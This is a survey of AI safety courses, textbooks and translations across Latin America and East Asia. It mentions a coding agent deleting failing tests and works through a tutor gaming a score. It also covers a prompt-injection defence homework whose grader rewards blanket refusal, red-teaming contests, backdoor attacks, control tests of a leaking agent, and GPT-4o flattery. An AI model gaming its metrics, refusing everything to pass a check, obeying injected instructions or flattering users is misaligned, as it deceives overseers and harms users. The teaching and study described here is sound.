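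### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to become unreliable once people or machines try to maximise it. Failures like the coding agent deleting the failing tests are called specification gaming, and they are often examples of this law.

Suppose an AI tutor has ten hours with each student and can divide them between ordinary reading and practice tests. The school wants students to understand what they read, but rewards the tutor for their test scores. If h is the number of hours spent on practice tests, the results are:

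score = 50 + 5h

ability = 60 + 4h − h²/2

| Hours of practice tests | Test score | Reading ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 |
| 4 | 70 | 68 |
| 8 | 90 | 60 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 |

The first four hours of practice raise both the score and the students' ability. Students get used to reading closely, and their mistakes show the tutor what to explain. After that, each extra hour adds five points to the score but takes time from reading, so ability falls. A tutor that maximises the score spends all ten hours on practice tests and leaves students with perfect marks but less ability than if they had done no practice tests.

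A weaker tutor would have done less damage. If it could only have found plans with up to four hours of practice, it would have chosen four, which happens to be best for the students. The school might then have concluded that test scores were a good measure and bought a more capable tutor. The Buenos Aires syllabus covers the same point in its warning that safeguards can fail against a system with enough power to optimise.

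AISAR, a scholarship programme for AI safety research in Buenos Aires, held a seminar on the theory of reward learning that covered how accurate a measure has to be before it is safe to maximise. One question in AISAR's announcement was whether there would be safe ways to optimise a goal specification if its error had a known limit.

A simple version of such a guarantee can be proved as follows. Suppose a plan's score never differs from its ability by more than e points, and the school chooses the plan with the highest score. The chosen plan then scores at least as high as the truly best plan. The best plan's score can understate its ability by at most e, and the chosen plan's score can overstate its ability by at most e, so the chosen plan is at most 2e points worse than the best one. If e is 3, the school loses no more than 6 points of ability.

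The limit has to hold for every plan the tutor might choose. A school that had only tried up to four hours of practice would have found an error of at most 10 points and expected to lose no more than 20. At ten hours the error is 50 points, so the guarantee allows a loss of 100, which rules nothing out on a 100-point scale. The actual loss of 18 points is within the limit the school expected only by luck, because the school had never measured the plan the tutor chose.

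### Companies in a race

Abriola's syllabus covers governance partly through game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It includes the "race to the bottom", in which competitors give up precautions that all of them would prefer to keep. The profits below show how this could happen when a company can either test a new model carefully or rush it out.

| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
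|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 3 | 1 |
| Company rushes | 4 | 2 |

The company earns one more by rushing, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both rush and earn 2, although both would have earned 3 by testing.

A regulator can change the result with a fine if the expected fine is above 1. A fine of 1.5 is enough if the regulator catches every company that rushes. If it catches only half, the expected fine is 0.75 and both companies still rush.

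The conclusion depends on the numbers in the table. Suppose rushing ahead of a careful rival earns only 2.5, perhaps because customers distrust untested models. The company now does best by copying its rival. If the rival tests with probability q, testing earns 1 + 2q on average and rushing earns 2 + 0.5q, so testing is better when q is above two-thirds. In that case, a promise that each company can check may be enough, without any fine. People who disagree about regulating AI companies often disagree, in effect, about which table is closer to the truth.

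### Practice and research around the course

The UBA syllabus describes the course as mostly theoretical. Students who want practical work can find it at the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), founded in 2024. BAISH's *Our Programs* lists a weekly research workshop in which participants reproduce recent papers by programming. Abriola is listed among the hub's advisers in BAISH's *Our Team*.

The hub also runs its own introductory course, based on online material from BlueDot, a British training organisation. It has nine discussion sessions and four project sessions. Participants who attend seven discussions and finish a project get a certificate, but BAISH calls the course unofficial and doesn't mention university credit. Participants need good English, and in practice so does anyone who does Abriola's readings.

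As a next step, AISAR pays advanced students $600 a month for six months to spend 20 hours a week on research in areas such as interpretability and oversight. This is about 520 hours in total, or eight times the class hours of the UBA course. Six scholars took part in the second half of 2025, and the next round has 15 places, according to BAISH's *Help the Argentinian AI safety community grow*. BAISH also counts more than 80 participants in its courses and at least five members who now work full-time in AI safety. These figures come from an appeal for donations and don't show how many of the people had taken Abriola's course.

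AISAR's online seminar brings in outside speakers. *Seminario AISAR* (Martinez Suñé, 2025), a message to a UBA faculty mailing list, invites readers to a talk on Safeguarded AI. This $70 million British programme aims to build AI systems with numerical safety guarantees for tasks such as balancing a power grid.

Some local research builds on topics from the syllabus. In a master's thesis that BAISH lists among its community's work, Joaquín Machulsky studied debate using images of handwritten digits. In the usual version of this experiment, two programs argue about which digit an image shows, each revealing a few pixels to a judge that can't see the rest. Machulsky examined debates in which the debaters have unequal abilities and the judge is weak. Unequal ability matters because the judge will choose the wrong digit if a skilled dishonest debater beats a less skilled honest one.

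### Brazil: regulation, attacks and disinformation

The best-documented Brazilian courses approach AI safety from other subjects. In July 2023, Gustavo Macedo taught an intensive course on AI regulation and governance at Insper, a private university in São Paulo. The students came from business, economics, engineering and computer science. Leandro Steiw reports in *Textos de alunos avaliam os riscos das tecnologias de inteligência artificial* that, after a week of mostly theoretical classes, five groups designed their own methods for assessing the risks of an AI product.

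The groups worked on a Volkswagen advertisement that used AI to show the singer Elis Regina, who died in 1982, performing with her daughter. They had to agree on what criteria such as vulnerability and responsibility meant, then find ways to measure them. This is good preparation for learning about Goodhart's law. For example, if a regulator checked only whether a video carried a label saying it was AI-generated, an advertiser could comply with a label too small to read. For their final assignment, the students wrote opinion articles and submitted them to newspapers and a magazine. Publication was optional, which was sensible because the course lasted only a few weeks.

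The Federal University of Santa Catarina offers an optional course on AI and information security to undergraduates in computer science and automation engineering. Half of its 72 class-hours are practical. The course programme, *Tópicos Especiais em Aplicações Tecnológicas I* (2025), gives 40 hours to case studies of real attacks on AI systems and possible remedies. It gives four hours each to attacks and defences in general, to privacy and ethics, and to regulation. Students also learn to use machine learning to detect network intruders, which is a different skill from protecting machine-learning systems.

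The course programme does not mention alignment, and the title, which means "Special Topics in Technological Applications I", does not mention AI. Brazilian universities use titles like this so that lecturers can change the content without creating a new course. A catalogue search for "AI" would miss this course and may miss similar ones elsewhere in Brazil.

Three federal universities, in Minas Gerais, Rio de Janeiro and Brasília, shared a course on AI and disinformation from August to November 2025. The 30-hour course, including 24 hours on Zoom, was worth two credits and open to undergraduates and graduate students. UFMG, the university in Minas Gerais, lists philosophy, law, communication and computing in its course description. Sharing the course let each university draw on specialists it might not have had itself. Students could learn how false videos affect an election, but UFMG's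 description does not suggest that the course covered AI models that mislead their own developers.

The University of São Paulo has a chair in responsible AI, set up with Google's involvement. At a ceremony in December 2025, Glauco Arbix presented its holder, Carlos Américo Pacheco, an engineer and economics professor who once ran the state's research funding agency. In his speech, *De olho no futuro*, Arbix (2025) named bias, disinformation and harm to jobs and democracy among the risks. He rejected both uncritical enthusiasm for AI and the view that an apocalypse is coming, and conceded that the chair's members could not design new algorithms.

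The chair plans to work on regulation, employment and *segurança dos sistemas* (the safety or security of systems). It is a research and policy post rather than a course, so its effect on teaching will depend on what its members do, and perhaps on whether Brazil creates its proposed AI safety institute.

### Chile, Mexico and Peru

The engineering school at the University of Chile offers a three-credit course on AI, people and societies. It has no prerequisites, and students spend 1.5 hours in class and 3.5 hours on their own work each week, according to Universidad de Chile's *Inteligencia Artificial*. In Mexico, UNAM's *Curso Inteligencia artificial* (2025) describes a philosophy course on the concepts, uses and limits of AI. Both courses could help engineers ask better questions about AI systems, but neither is a course in testing them.

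For a university internship, a group of data engineering students at the Polytechnic University of Yucatán in Mérida, Mexico, worked through ARENA's technical exercises, beginning with how to build a version of GPT-2. They then wrote a guide in Spanish for other beginners, Polanco and Chan's *AI safety guide for true beginners by true begginers*. It treats AI safety and AI ethics as separate subjects.

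The guide openly describes how overwhelming the material was at first, which would probably reassure a nervous reader. It also wrongly describes the last stage of any model as a "safety layer" that checks every answer, an error that a specialist teacher might have caught. Some companies add such a filter, but much of a chatbot's caution comes from training such as RLHF, and many freely downloadable models have no filter.

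In Peru, an AI engineering degree, apparently at ESAN University in Lima, has a three-credit course called *Seguridad en Inteligencia Artificial* and another on social implications, risks and regulation. Of the degree's four specialisations, business requires both courses, robotics requires only the first, human-centred design requires only the second, and cognitive systems and advanced AI requires neither, according to *Ingeniería en Inteligencia Artificial*. Without a syllabus, it is unclear whether *seguridad* here means safety or security.

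Dedicated AI safety courses in Colombia and Uruguay are hard to find from outside. This is weak evidence that none exist, since a Brazilian course can cover AI safety even when its title doesn't mention it.

### Does ethics come first?

UBA's computing department proposed a course on AI and ethics for March 2019, five years before Abriola's course on AI safety. The ethics course was to last 32 hours and be worth two doctoral points, with a parallel version for undergraduates, according to Universidad de Buenos Aires' *Inteligencia Artificial y Ética* (2019).

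The ethics course also has a clearer assessment. Each class begins with a multiple-choice test on that day's reading, and a student who fails more than two tests can't go on to the final essay. According to the Universidad de Buenos Aires course programme, the essay analyses the ethics of an AI application that the course hasn't covered. For example, a student could write an excellent essay about which pupils lose most from the AI tutor's many practice tests without explaining why the tutor chose those tests.

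Courses on AI and society are also more numerous, and more faculties teach them. At UBA alone, the social science faculty offers a diploma (Universidad de Buenos Aires, *Inteligencia Artificial y Sociedad*, 2026). A philosophy seminar examines how algorithms can deepen inequality (Universidad de Buenos Aires, *Inteligencia Artificial y Política*, 2025), and the law faculty's course on AI and human rights covers data protection, public administration and the courts (Universidad de Buenos Aires, 2025). These faculties can add AI to an existing subject because they already have people who can teach inequality or data protection, whereas a course on mesa-optimisers needs someone who has studied them.

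Requiring a course is stronger evidence of priority than offering one. The National University of La Plata (UNLP), also in Argentina, requires fifth-year computing students on its current plan to take a course on ethical, social and professional questions. The aims in UNLP's *Aspectos Eticos Sociales y Profesionales Avanzados de Informatica* (2026) include workplace health and safety, and *seguridad* there refers to accidents at work, so the course covers professional ethics broadly and is not mainly about AI.

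Other evidence goes against this idea. UBA gave its safety course twice as many hours as its ethics course, and up to one more point. The safety syllabus has no topic on bias or privacy. Santa Catarina gives ten times as many hours to attack cases as to privacy and ethics. The Peruvian degree requires *seguridad* in as many specialisations as social implications, and the students in Yucatán began with code.

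Universities in the region therefore seem to offer more courses on ethics than on alignment, and at UBA the ethics courses came first. But ethics does not always get more hours or make up more of what an individual student learns. Even the difference in the number of courses is uncertain, because nobody seems to have surveyed Latin American syllabuses as Mittal and colleagues did in India. Indian and European universities also teach a good deal about fairness and regulation but little or nothing about alignment.

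The order could also have changed since 2019. UBA approves courses like these for five years at a time, so the earlier ethics course would have needed renewal at about the time Abriola's safety course was due to start. Doctoral students could take both if the department renewed the ethics course; otherwise, only the safety course may have remained.

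## Taiwan, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea and other countries

Hung-yi Lee, a professor of electrical engineering at National Taiwan University (NTU) in Taipei, teaches generative AI in Mandarin and puts the slides and recordings online. Lee's 2024 introductory course required no programming, university mathematics or earlier study of AI, according to its opening slides. One lecture was on the safety of language models, so students could learn something about safety without choosing a course on it.

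### Four problems in one lecture

Lee (李, 2024), in *大型語言模型的各種安全性議題* ("Safety Issues of Large Language Models"), covers four problems: models make false statements, they may be biased, it is hard to tell whether a model wrote a text, and people can trick models. Lee says the lecture mainly points out problems and that students can find solutions in the papers it cites.

Lee suggests checking a model's output for false statements before the user sees it. One method Lee cites, FActScore, splits a text into small claims and checks each one against a reference source. If the source supports 16 of a biography's 20 claims, the biography scores 80%. This method can miss errors in how the claims fit together. Suppose a chemist born in Tainan shares a name with someone who studied the violin in Vienna. A biography that merged the two into one person would score 100%. Lee also cites D-FActScore, a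 later version that deals with such mix-ups.

To measure bias, a tester can send a model two messages that differ only in gender. In Lee's example, one user complains of being ignored by a boyfriend, and the model replies that the boyfriend is awful. Another user has the same complaint about a girlfriend, and the model replies that it is nothing much. A second program scores the tone of each reply, and the gap between the scores measures the bias. Testers can also train another language model to look for messages that produce large gaps:

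maximise |S(M(x)) − S(M(x′))|

Here x is a message, x′ is the same message with the gender changed, M gives the model's reply and S gives its score. The search finds the worst cases but doesn't measure how common they are. If 3 of 1,000 ordinary messages produce a gap of 0.5 and the rest produce none, the average gap is 0.0015, but a successful search will find the gap of 0.5.

Lee then shows examples of bias in ranking job applicants, writing feedback on employees and answering political questions. Lee tells students that the course does not cover which biases developers ought to correct. A course on responsibility would probably spend several weeks on that question.

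On machine-written text, Lee warns that training a program to detect it is not easy, then turns to research on how much of the peer reviewing at AI conferences involves ChatGPT. Some words became unusually common in reviews after ChatGPT came out, which makes it possible to estimate the overall share without identifying individual reviews. Suppose a word appears in 1% of reviews by people, 11% of reviews by chatbots and 2% of this year's reviews. If a is the share that chatbots wrote, then:

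0.01(1 − a) + 0.11a = 0.02

This gives a = 0.1, or 10% of reviews. But only 0.1 × 0.11 / 0.02 = 55% of the reviews that contain the word come from chatbots. An editor who accused every reviewer who used the word would be wrong nearly half the time.

Lee also explains watermarking, in a simpler form than the one Wang and colleagues teach in Beijing. The model favours green words in odd-numbered positions and red words in even-numbered ones. Lee tells students that real methods are more complicated, and one reason is that this version is very easy to break. Suppose 65% of the words in a 200-word text have the expected colour. If someone deletes a word near the middle, every later word switches between odd and even positions, so only 35% of the second half matches. About half the words in the whole text then match, as in a text with no watermark. When the previous word determines which words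 are green and which are red, the same deletion affects only the next word.

### From a lecture to a homework exercise

No lecture in Lee's 2025 and 2026 courses has safety in its title. The closest successor to the 2024 course is Introduction to Generative AI and Machine Learning, which ran in autumn 2025. National Taiwan University (2025) lists ten lectures, from the basic principles of generative AI to how it produces images and speech. Lee now explains false statements when teaching those principles. A language model continues a text with likely words, so it may invent a plausible web address, as in an example from Lee's slides. Lee compares the model to someone in a dark room who can only guess today's date unless the user supplies it. This is arguably a better place for the topic, because students learn why the errors happen.

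Bias and the detection of machine-written text do not appear in the later lecture titles, though Lee may still mention them. In the autumn 2025 course sheet, Lee strongly recommends the 2024 recordings as preparation, so students can still find the older material.

Lee's spring course, Machine Learning, is more technical. National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning 2025 Spring* (2025) includes a lecture on pretraining and alignment and a homework exercise on RLHF. In Lee's slides, "alignment" refers only to a training stage. *Machine Learning 2026 Spring* (2026) starts with AI agents and has two lectures on models that improve themselves. An alignment course would cover how people could keep control of such models, but the lecture titles don't show whether Lee covers this.

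The fourth problem, tricking models, was the subject of a homework assignment in autumn 2025. *LLM Malicious Instruction Defense*, by the teaching assistants Biao, Dong and Lin (標, 董 and 林, 2025), gave students a model meant to translate everything into Chinese. Ten attacks were designed to make it print a particular English sentence instead. Students wrote extra instructions to protect the model and earned one point for each attack that failed. They could see eight of the attacks beforehand but were not allowed to copy them into their instructions. The other two stayed hidden until after the deadline.

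The marking program checked only whether the exact sentence appeared. A defence therefore counted as successful even if the model printed the sentence in lower case, and a student could earn full marks with a model that refused to translate anything.

The spring 2026 version, *LLM Malicious Instruction Defense* (Dong, Chen and Xu [董, 陳 and 許], 2026), partly fixes this by requiring the model to put each reply between a start tag and an end tag. For each of 14 attacks, the model earns half a point for avoiding the forbidden sentence and half a point for using the tags correctly. A model that always refuses without using the tags therefore earns 7 points. But by the published criteria, a model that always writes "no" between the tags would earn full marks, because the criteria don't measure whether the reply is useful to the user. Lee could use the exercise to teach Goodhart's law.

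The new version also makes the hidden attacks matter less. Students can see ten of the 14 attacks, and the mark is capped at 10 points, so a student who defends against only the visible ones still gets full marks. In the autumn version, that student would have got eight points. Students have about three weeks and five submissions a day, which allows roughly 100 attempts at the visible attacks. A defence adjusted that many times to the same attacks may well fail against a new one. The assistants could restore the incentive to prepare for unseen attacks by making the hidden ones worth more.

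An earlier version of Lee's machine learning course had 15 programming labs, including one on attacks and one on explaining a model's outputs, according to *National Taiwan University*, a student-made guide on csdiy.wiki.

### How many people Lee's courses reach

Lee's YouTube channel has more than 350,000 subscribers, according to National Taiwan University's *Principal Investigator*. It had 48,000 in October 2019, when its videos had more than four million views, according to Lee's older website. The channel covers all of Lee's teaching, so these figures don't measure the safety lecture's audience.

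Far fewer people do the homework. Kuan-Yi Lee, a teaching assistant, counted more than 750 students in spring 2025 and more than 1,100 that autumn. National Taiwan University limited the spring 2026 course to about 700. Others can sit in, but the assistants don't mark their work.

The autumn course had room for 2,080 students, with 1,000 places planned for NTU and 20 for each partner university, which implies 54 partners. The partners belong to TAICA, an AI teaching alliance funded by Taiwan's education ministry. They can list the course as their own, as Tunghai University does in its catalogue. According to TAICA (2025), a teacher at the student's own university gives the marks in a "satellite" course, while in a "mirror" course the lead teacher gives them and the student's university only helps with practical matters such as exams.

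Lee's autumn course bases all its marks on ten homework exercises worth 10 points each, whereas India's national course relies mainly on a supervised exam. A student who skipped the exercise on defending a model would need an average of 6.7 on the other nine to reach the pass mark of 60. Lee tells students that even those who can't program can get at least six points per exercise by following the assistants' instructions. A student can therefore pass without showing that they could design a defence alone.

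AI marks some of the homework. Students have to accept in advance that it may make mistakes, and they can appeal. This grading system would be a good case to discuss in a course on responsible AI.

### Alignment as data governance

Hong Kong Baptist University's *AI Alignment and Data Governance* describes a three-unit course taught in English, probably for master's students. It defines AI alignment as an emerging area that aims to "bring AI systems in line with human values", which would also fit the alignment courses in Beijing or Bonn. But the same sentence gives a second aim, using the power of data to serve humanity, and most of the course is about that.

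Students debate data equity, or who gains and who loses from how organisations collect and use data. They look for bias on major digital platforms, study how governments and companies govern data, and try tools for auditing AI systems. The description doesn't mention RLHF, interpretability, scalable oversight or loss of control.

A student on the Hong Kong course might audit the job advertisements on a video platform by creating 1,000 test accounts for men and 1,000 for women. Suppose an advertisement for an engineering job appears on 80 of the men's accounts and 48 of the women's. The women's rate is 60% of the men's, and chance would rarely produce such a large gap. The audit doesn't reveal the cause, which could be a stereotype learned by the platform's model or other advertisers outbidding this one to reach women.

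A student on Bonn's alignment course would be more likely to ask what the platform had trained its model to do. If the platform rewarded the model for minutes watched, the model might have learned to show frightening videos to anxious people. If it did this to men and women equally, an audit for gender bias would not detect the problem. A model can also do what its developers intended and still be unfair to women because they never considered fairness.

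Hong Kong Baptist University's use of "alignment" is reasonable because fairness is a human value, and Shen's course in Shanghai also uses the word broadly. But an employer who sees the word on a transcript can't assume that the graduate knows how RLHF works. A student who learned about alignment as a training stage at NTU might have covered almost none of the same material as one who learned about it as data governance in Hong Kong.

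Other Hong Kong universities use plainer titles. The University of Hong Kong offers an AI safety course, and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) includes a safety lecture in a course on large language models. In *Language Model Safety, Attack, and Defense*, Junxian He (2025) first reviews why models become biased, then discusses toxic output and how models learn it during pretraining.

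| Course | Level or entry | Language | Topics related to safety | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU, Introduction to Generative AI and Machine Learning, autumn 2025 | Undergraduate, no background needed | Mandarin | False statements, prompt injection | Ten homework exercises |
| NTU, Machine Learning, spring 2026 | Priority for engineering and computing students | Mandarin | Prompt injection | Ten homework exercises |
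| Hong Kong Baptist University, AI Alignment and Data Governance | Probably master's | English | Data equity, bias, governance, auditing | Not in the course description |
| HKUST, Large Language Models, autumn 2025 | Undergraduate | English | Bias, toxic output, attacks and defences | Not in the lecture slides |

### Practice and discussion in Japan and South Korea

Tan and colleagues' course in Japan combines safety with practical work in teams. Another Japanese team got much shorter practice in a contest whose final round was held in Singapore in November 2024 (University of Tokyo, 2024). In that round, teams tried to make language models give unethical answers. They spent two hours testing models in English and their own languages, then two hours testing for cultural bias using only English.

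Human annotators checked the flagged conversations as they came in. Unlike the marking program in Taipei, they could recognise a harmful answer in any wording. But their method would be hard to use in a large course. If 1,100 students each submitted one defence to be tested against ten attacks, teaching assistants would need about 92 hours to read the 11,000 replies at 30 seconds each.

A laboratory at Seoul National University discussed AI safety at its regular, non-credit seminar in May 2025. Lee Ji-hu (이, 2025), in *Safety evaluations hub*, presented a web page that OpenAI had launched six days earlier to publish safety test results for its models. Citing a newspaper, Lee said the page's stated purpose was transparency but its real purpose was to answer criticism. Critics had accused OpenAI of rushing its safety tests, and users had complained that an update released less than a month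 before the seminar made GPT-4o flatter them, even when they described doing something wrong. OpenAI admitted the flattery, which is a central problem in alignment.

These examples come from a few universities in East Asia. Universities in Israel, Turkey, Russia, the Gulf states, Vietnam, Indonesia and French-speaking Africa may also teach the subject, but finding out would require searching their catalogues in the local languages.

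### How a university can start

Adding a session to a popular course is probably the easiest way to begin, because the course already has a teacher, students and credits. Junxian He did this at HKUST and adapted some of the slides from a course at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, which saved preparation. However, such sessions are also easy to drop. Lee's safety lecture lasted one year as a separate part of the introductory course, whereas the exercise on prompt injection was used again in a second course, perhaps because a new team of assistants could adapt the previous team's slides.

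A visiting lecturer can cover a subject that nobody on the staff knows well. In Shanghai Jiao Tong's language model course, for example, a philosopher gives the lecture on alignment. Lee's course could add a guest lecture on safety, since its spring 2026 timetable already includes sessions by an outside professor and by the research team of Appier, a Taiwanese AI company, though neither entry mentions safety. Visitors rarely set or mark the homework, however, so students may treat their lectures as optional.

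Staff from a national institute could teach from experience of testing models, which few lecturers have. Taiwan's closest example is a research project rather than a course. *GenAI Safety Assessment* (2025) describes the project, which the National Institute of Cyber Security funds to test Taiwanese language models. The researchers build programs that detect harmful output and others that search automatically for a model's weaknesses. Research assistants on such a project learn skills they could later teach, but students in ordinary courses benefit only if someone turns the work into a lecture or an exercise.

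Ethics courses offer AI safety a more stable place in the curriculum. TAICA's *113-2學年度主導課程資料* (2024) lists AI ethics among six shared courses for spring 2025, so a small college could offer it without hiring a specialist. The list doesn't make the course compulsory, but a university that already requires ethics could use part of that requirement for AI safety. Whether students learned about alignment would depend on the teacher.

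## Textbooks, translations and the language of readings

Most of the literature on AI safety is in English. A lecturer who adds the subject to a course in Mandarin, Spanish or French can assign translations or new material written by local specialists. Otherwise, students read the English papers at home and discuss them in their own language, as they presumably do in Abriola's course in Buenos Aires.

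### Translated books

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) is about keeping AI under control, and the off-switch problem in the Brno course comes from the same line of thought. *New Translations of Human Compatible* (2021), a notice from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, lists four editions.

| Language | Translator | Place and year | Title, put back into English |
|---|---|---|---|
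| Ukrainian | Viktoria Zenhyea | Kyiv, 2020 | Compatible with a Human: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control |
| Turkish | Barış Satılmış | Ankara, 2021 | Artificial Intelligence for Humanity: Artificial Intelligence and the Control Problem |
| Korean | Lee Han-eum | Seoul, 2021 | How to Make Artificial Intelligence That Coexists with Humans |
| Japanese | Nobuhiko Matsui | Tokyo, 2021 | AI Reborn (approximately) |

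The Korean and Japanese titles, at least as CHAI gives them, don't mention control, so a student looking for books on the control problem could easily miss them.

The book also has a Chinese edition, endorsed by Huang Tiejun, a scientist on a committee that advises on China's AI policy, and Zhang Hongjiang, who chaired the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Zhang also discussed the book with Russell at a Chinese AI conference. Their support may have made the subject more respectable, but it doesn't show that any lecturer assigned the book. The link between translation and teaching is clearer in Brno, where the book's Czech translator, Zlatuška, teaches the course.

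The Polish anthology *Sztuczna inteligencja* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects pieces by Bill Joy, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others. It includes Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on instrumental convergence, which Abriola's students read in English. The Polish version appeared 12 years after the original, but the delay mattered little because the paper's argument doesn't depend on any particular model.

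Other material ages much faster. *AI Safety Dance*, an online primer by Nicky Case with comics and flashcards, has a partial version in Brazilian Portuguese. Most of its introduction is still in English after the summary of proposed solutions. The translated part repeats a May 2024 claim, now long out of date, that image generators make mistakes when drawing more than three objects. Its explanation of specification gaming is still accurate.

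Complete Chinese, Spanish or French versions of BlueDot's courses are hard to find. So are translations of Dan Hendrycks's textbook, which students in Freiburg read a chapter at a time. The Directory of Open Access Books lists the textbook's language as English. It is free to download and meant for advanced undergraduates and postgraduates. According to its website, it opens with malicious use, competition between developers, careless organisations and rogue AI before explaining how machine learning works.

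Chinese students can get some of this material indirectly. Ji and colleagues' Chinese survey draws on Hendrycks's work in its section on risks other than misalignment. Around 2022, Concordia, which works on AI safety in China, translated some English texts on alignment to publicise what it called the country's first lecture series on the subject.

A course like BlueDot's is awkward to translate because much of it consists of links to other people's writing. An early appeal for the AI Safety Atlas on the crowdfunding site Manifund criticised courses for relying on a "patchwork" of blog posts and papers that differed in style and technical depth. A translator might need permission from dozens of authors, and would have to repeat the process each time the organisers replaced a reading.

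### Finding words for alignment

Ji and 24 co-authors published the Peking University survey that set out the RICE principles in English in October 2023. A 21-page Chinese version with four authors followed in a conference volume in July 2024. Ji and colleagues describe the Chinese version as friendly to beginners and refer readers to the English one for more detail. The Chinese version covers five approaches to scalable oversight in about a page, enough for a student to recognise them but not to work through any of them. Its open licence lets lecturers adapt or translate it if they credit the source.

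In Chinese, alignment is *duiqi* (对齐), which also means lining up text on a page. The survey by Ji and colleagues prints the English terms for its four principles next to the Chinese ones, so students can look them up in either language. Some of its other translations slightly change the meaning. "Misalignment" becomes "alignment failure", which suggests that somebody tried to align the system. The "hacking" in "reward hacking" becomes *pojie* (破解), a word for cracking passwords or software. A student from a security course might think this involves an attacker, when the model is only exploiting a badly chosen reward.

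The vocabulary isn't settled even within the survey, which uses two Chinese words for "superalignment". One list of dangerous behaviour also describes misaligned systems as seeking "rights" (权利) instead of "power" (权力), a slip that could puzzle a beginner. Both words are pronounced *quanli*, and the survey uses the correct characters elsewhere.

*Large Language Model Alignment* (Xiong, 2023), a Chinese-language survey from Tianjin University, starts from the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence and concludes that general AI has to combine *zhi* (智, intelligence) with *shan* (善, goodness). The English abstract uses "capability" and "alignment" instead, which changes the claim, because a model aligned with a fraudster would not be good.

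Portuguese has an equivalent for alignment, *alinhamento*, and the Brazilian version of *AI Safety Dance* uses *segurança* for safety, with the English in brackets. The word "humane" is harder to translate. Case distinguishes humane values from human ones because people can be cruel. The translation uses *valores de humanidade*, but *humanidade* can mean humankind as well as kindness, so a Brazilian reader could miss the distinction and take the phrase to mean whatever values people happen to have.

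Polish usually uses *bezpieczeństwo* for both "safety" and "security", so the Polish anthology needed a way to distinguish them. Its subtitle pairs *bezpieczeństwo* with *zabezpieczenia* (safeguards), while the title of its introduction pairs it with *ochrona* (protection). Both choices are sensible, but a student who reads *ochrona* in an article may not connect it with *zabezpieczenia* on the cover.

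### Chinese textbooks and their English editions

Fang Binxing, a network security specialist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, published the textbook *人工智能安全* (AI *anquan*) in 2020. In July 2025, Springer published his 378-page English book, *Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety* (Fang, 2025), whose title includes both English words for *anquan*. It probably grew out of the Chinese textbook, though Springer doesn't describe it as a translation.

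Fang distinguishes AI for security, such as a program that detects network intruders, from AI security and AI safety. *AI Security*, a chapter by Gu, Wang and colleagues, including Fang, very likely belongs to this book. It covers weaknesses in an AI system's data, framework, algorithm, model and operation. In a hospital program that reads X-rays, for instance, someone could have mislabelled the training scans, the software library could contain a bug, or a technician could have left the program open to outsiders.

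The book also discusses what Fang calls the "artificial intelligence actant", apparently an AI system that acts by itself, and a hoop to keep it safe. The hoop may come from the novel *Journey to the West*, in which a metal band around the Monkey King's head keeps him obedient. The idea of restraining such a system is closer to the problem of loss of control than anything in the Zhejiang slides.

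English readers can't always rely on the distinction in the title. In the abstract of another chapter, *The Future of AI Security*, Gu and Fang write "AI security problems" in one sentence and "AI safety threats" in the next. If both phrases translate *anquan*, readers may see a contrast that the authors didn't intend.

The Fudan University textbook *Artificial Intelligence Data and Model Safety* (Jiang, Ma and Wu, 2025) has the same mixture, with "security" in nine of its 11 chapter headings.

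| Chapters | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Introduction, basics of machine learning, basics of AI security |
| 4–5 | Attacks on data, then defences |
| 6–7 | Adversarial attacks, then defences |
| 8–9 | Backdoor attacks, then defences |
| 10 | Extraction, or stealing a model by querying it |
| 11 | Future prospects |

Attacks and defences get three chapters each, and the tenth chapter's heading mentions both. The pairing would suit practical work. One student could train a program to misread any road sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit, and another could try to find the backdoor without knowing about the sticker. They could then check whether removing the backdoor had made the program worse at reading ordinary signs. No chapter heading mentions alignment, bias or loss of control.

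The book is for graduate students in computer science, AI and software engineering. Jiang and colleagues' English edition could suit a course like the one in Santa Catarina, which spends most of its time on attacks, though publication abroad doesn't show that anyone there teaches from it. Fudan's library also lists the English edition in the School of Management's collection.

Textbooks written in Chinese can still depend on English-language work. A later Chinese book with the same title as Fang's lists 81 references, 53 of them in English. These include Yampolskiy's anthology, the influential 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the English edition of *Human Compatible*. Some first names appear as surnames in the list, so *Human Compatible* is listed under "Stuart R" instead of Russell, and a student who searched a library catalogue for that name might not find the book.

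### From French course notes to Buenos Aires

The *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) began as teaching material for the Turing Seminar in France and is now an English textbook of more than 600 pages. It roughly keeps the seminar's original order, starting with what AI systems can do and ending with interpretability. The second chapter sorts risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, the last of which arise when AI interacts with things like markets or elections. Chapters on strategies, governance and evaluations follow. The next three cover how to tell a system what people want, why it might learn a different goal anyway, and how people can supervise work they can't easily check.

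The evaluations chapter separates three questions that are easy to confuse. In the case of the travel agent and the passport number, a capability test would check whether the agent could find the number and send it to a stranger if told to. A propensity test would check whether it does so during ordinary bookings. A control test would check whether the safeguards stop an agent that is trying to leak the number. An agent that is able to leak the number could still be safe to use if the safeguards reliably stopped it.

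The Atlas also comes with a guide for discussion leaders. Camille Berger, who co-led the Turing Seminar while the book was in development, credited the guide with most of the "heavy-lifting" because it supplied good questions for the class. This is one teacher's opinion, posted as a comment on Manifund's *AI Safety Atlas*, a request for donations. Such a guide could help the course spread beyond its first teachers, since a new lecturer may find it harder to plan an hour of discussion than to read a chapter. According to the request, organisers from 13 university groups asked for discussion guides and printed copies in 2024.

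According to the 2025 appeal, the book's readers include about 100 students a year at the two French schools, 250 at ML4Good bootcamps, about 80 in a programme called AI Safety Collab and 30 to 50 in Vancouver. On these figures, more than half of the readers were at bootcamps and about a fifth were on the French university courses. CeSIA also promotes the book to independent study groups.

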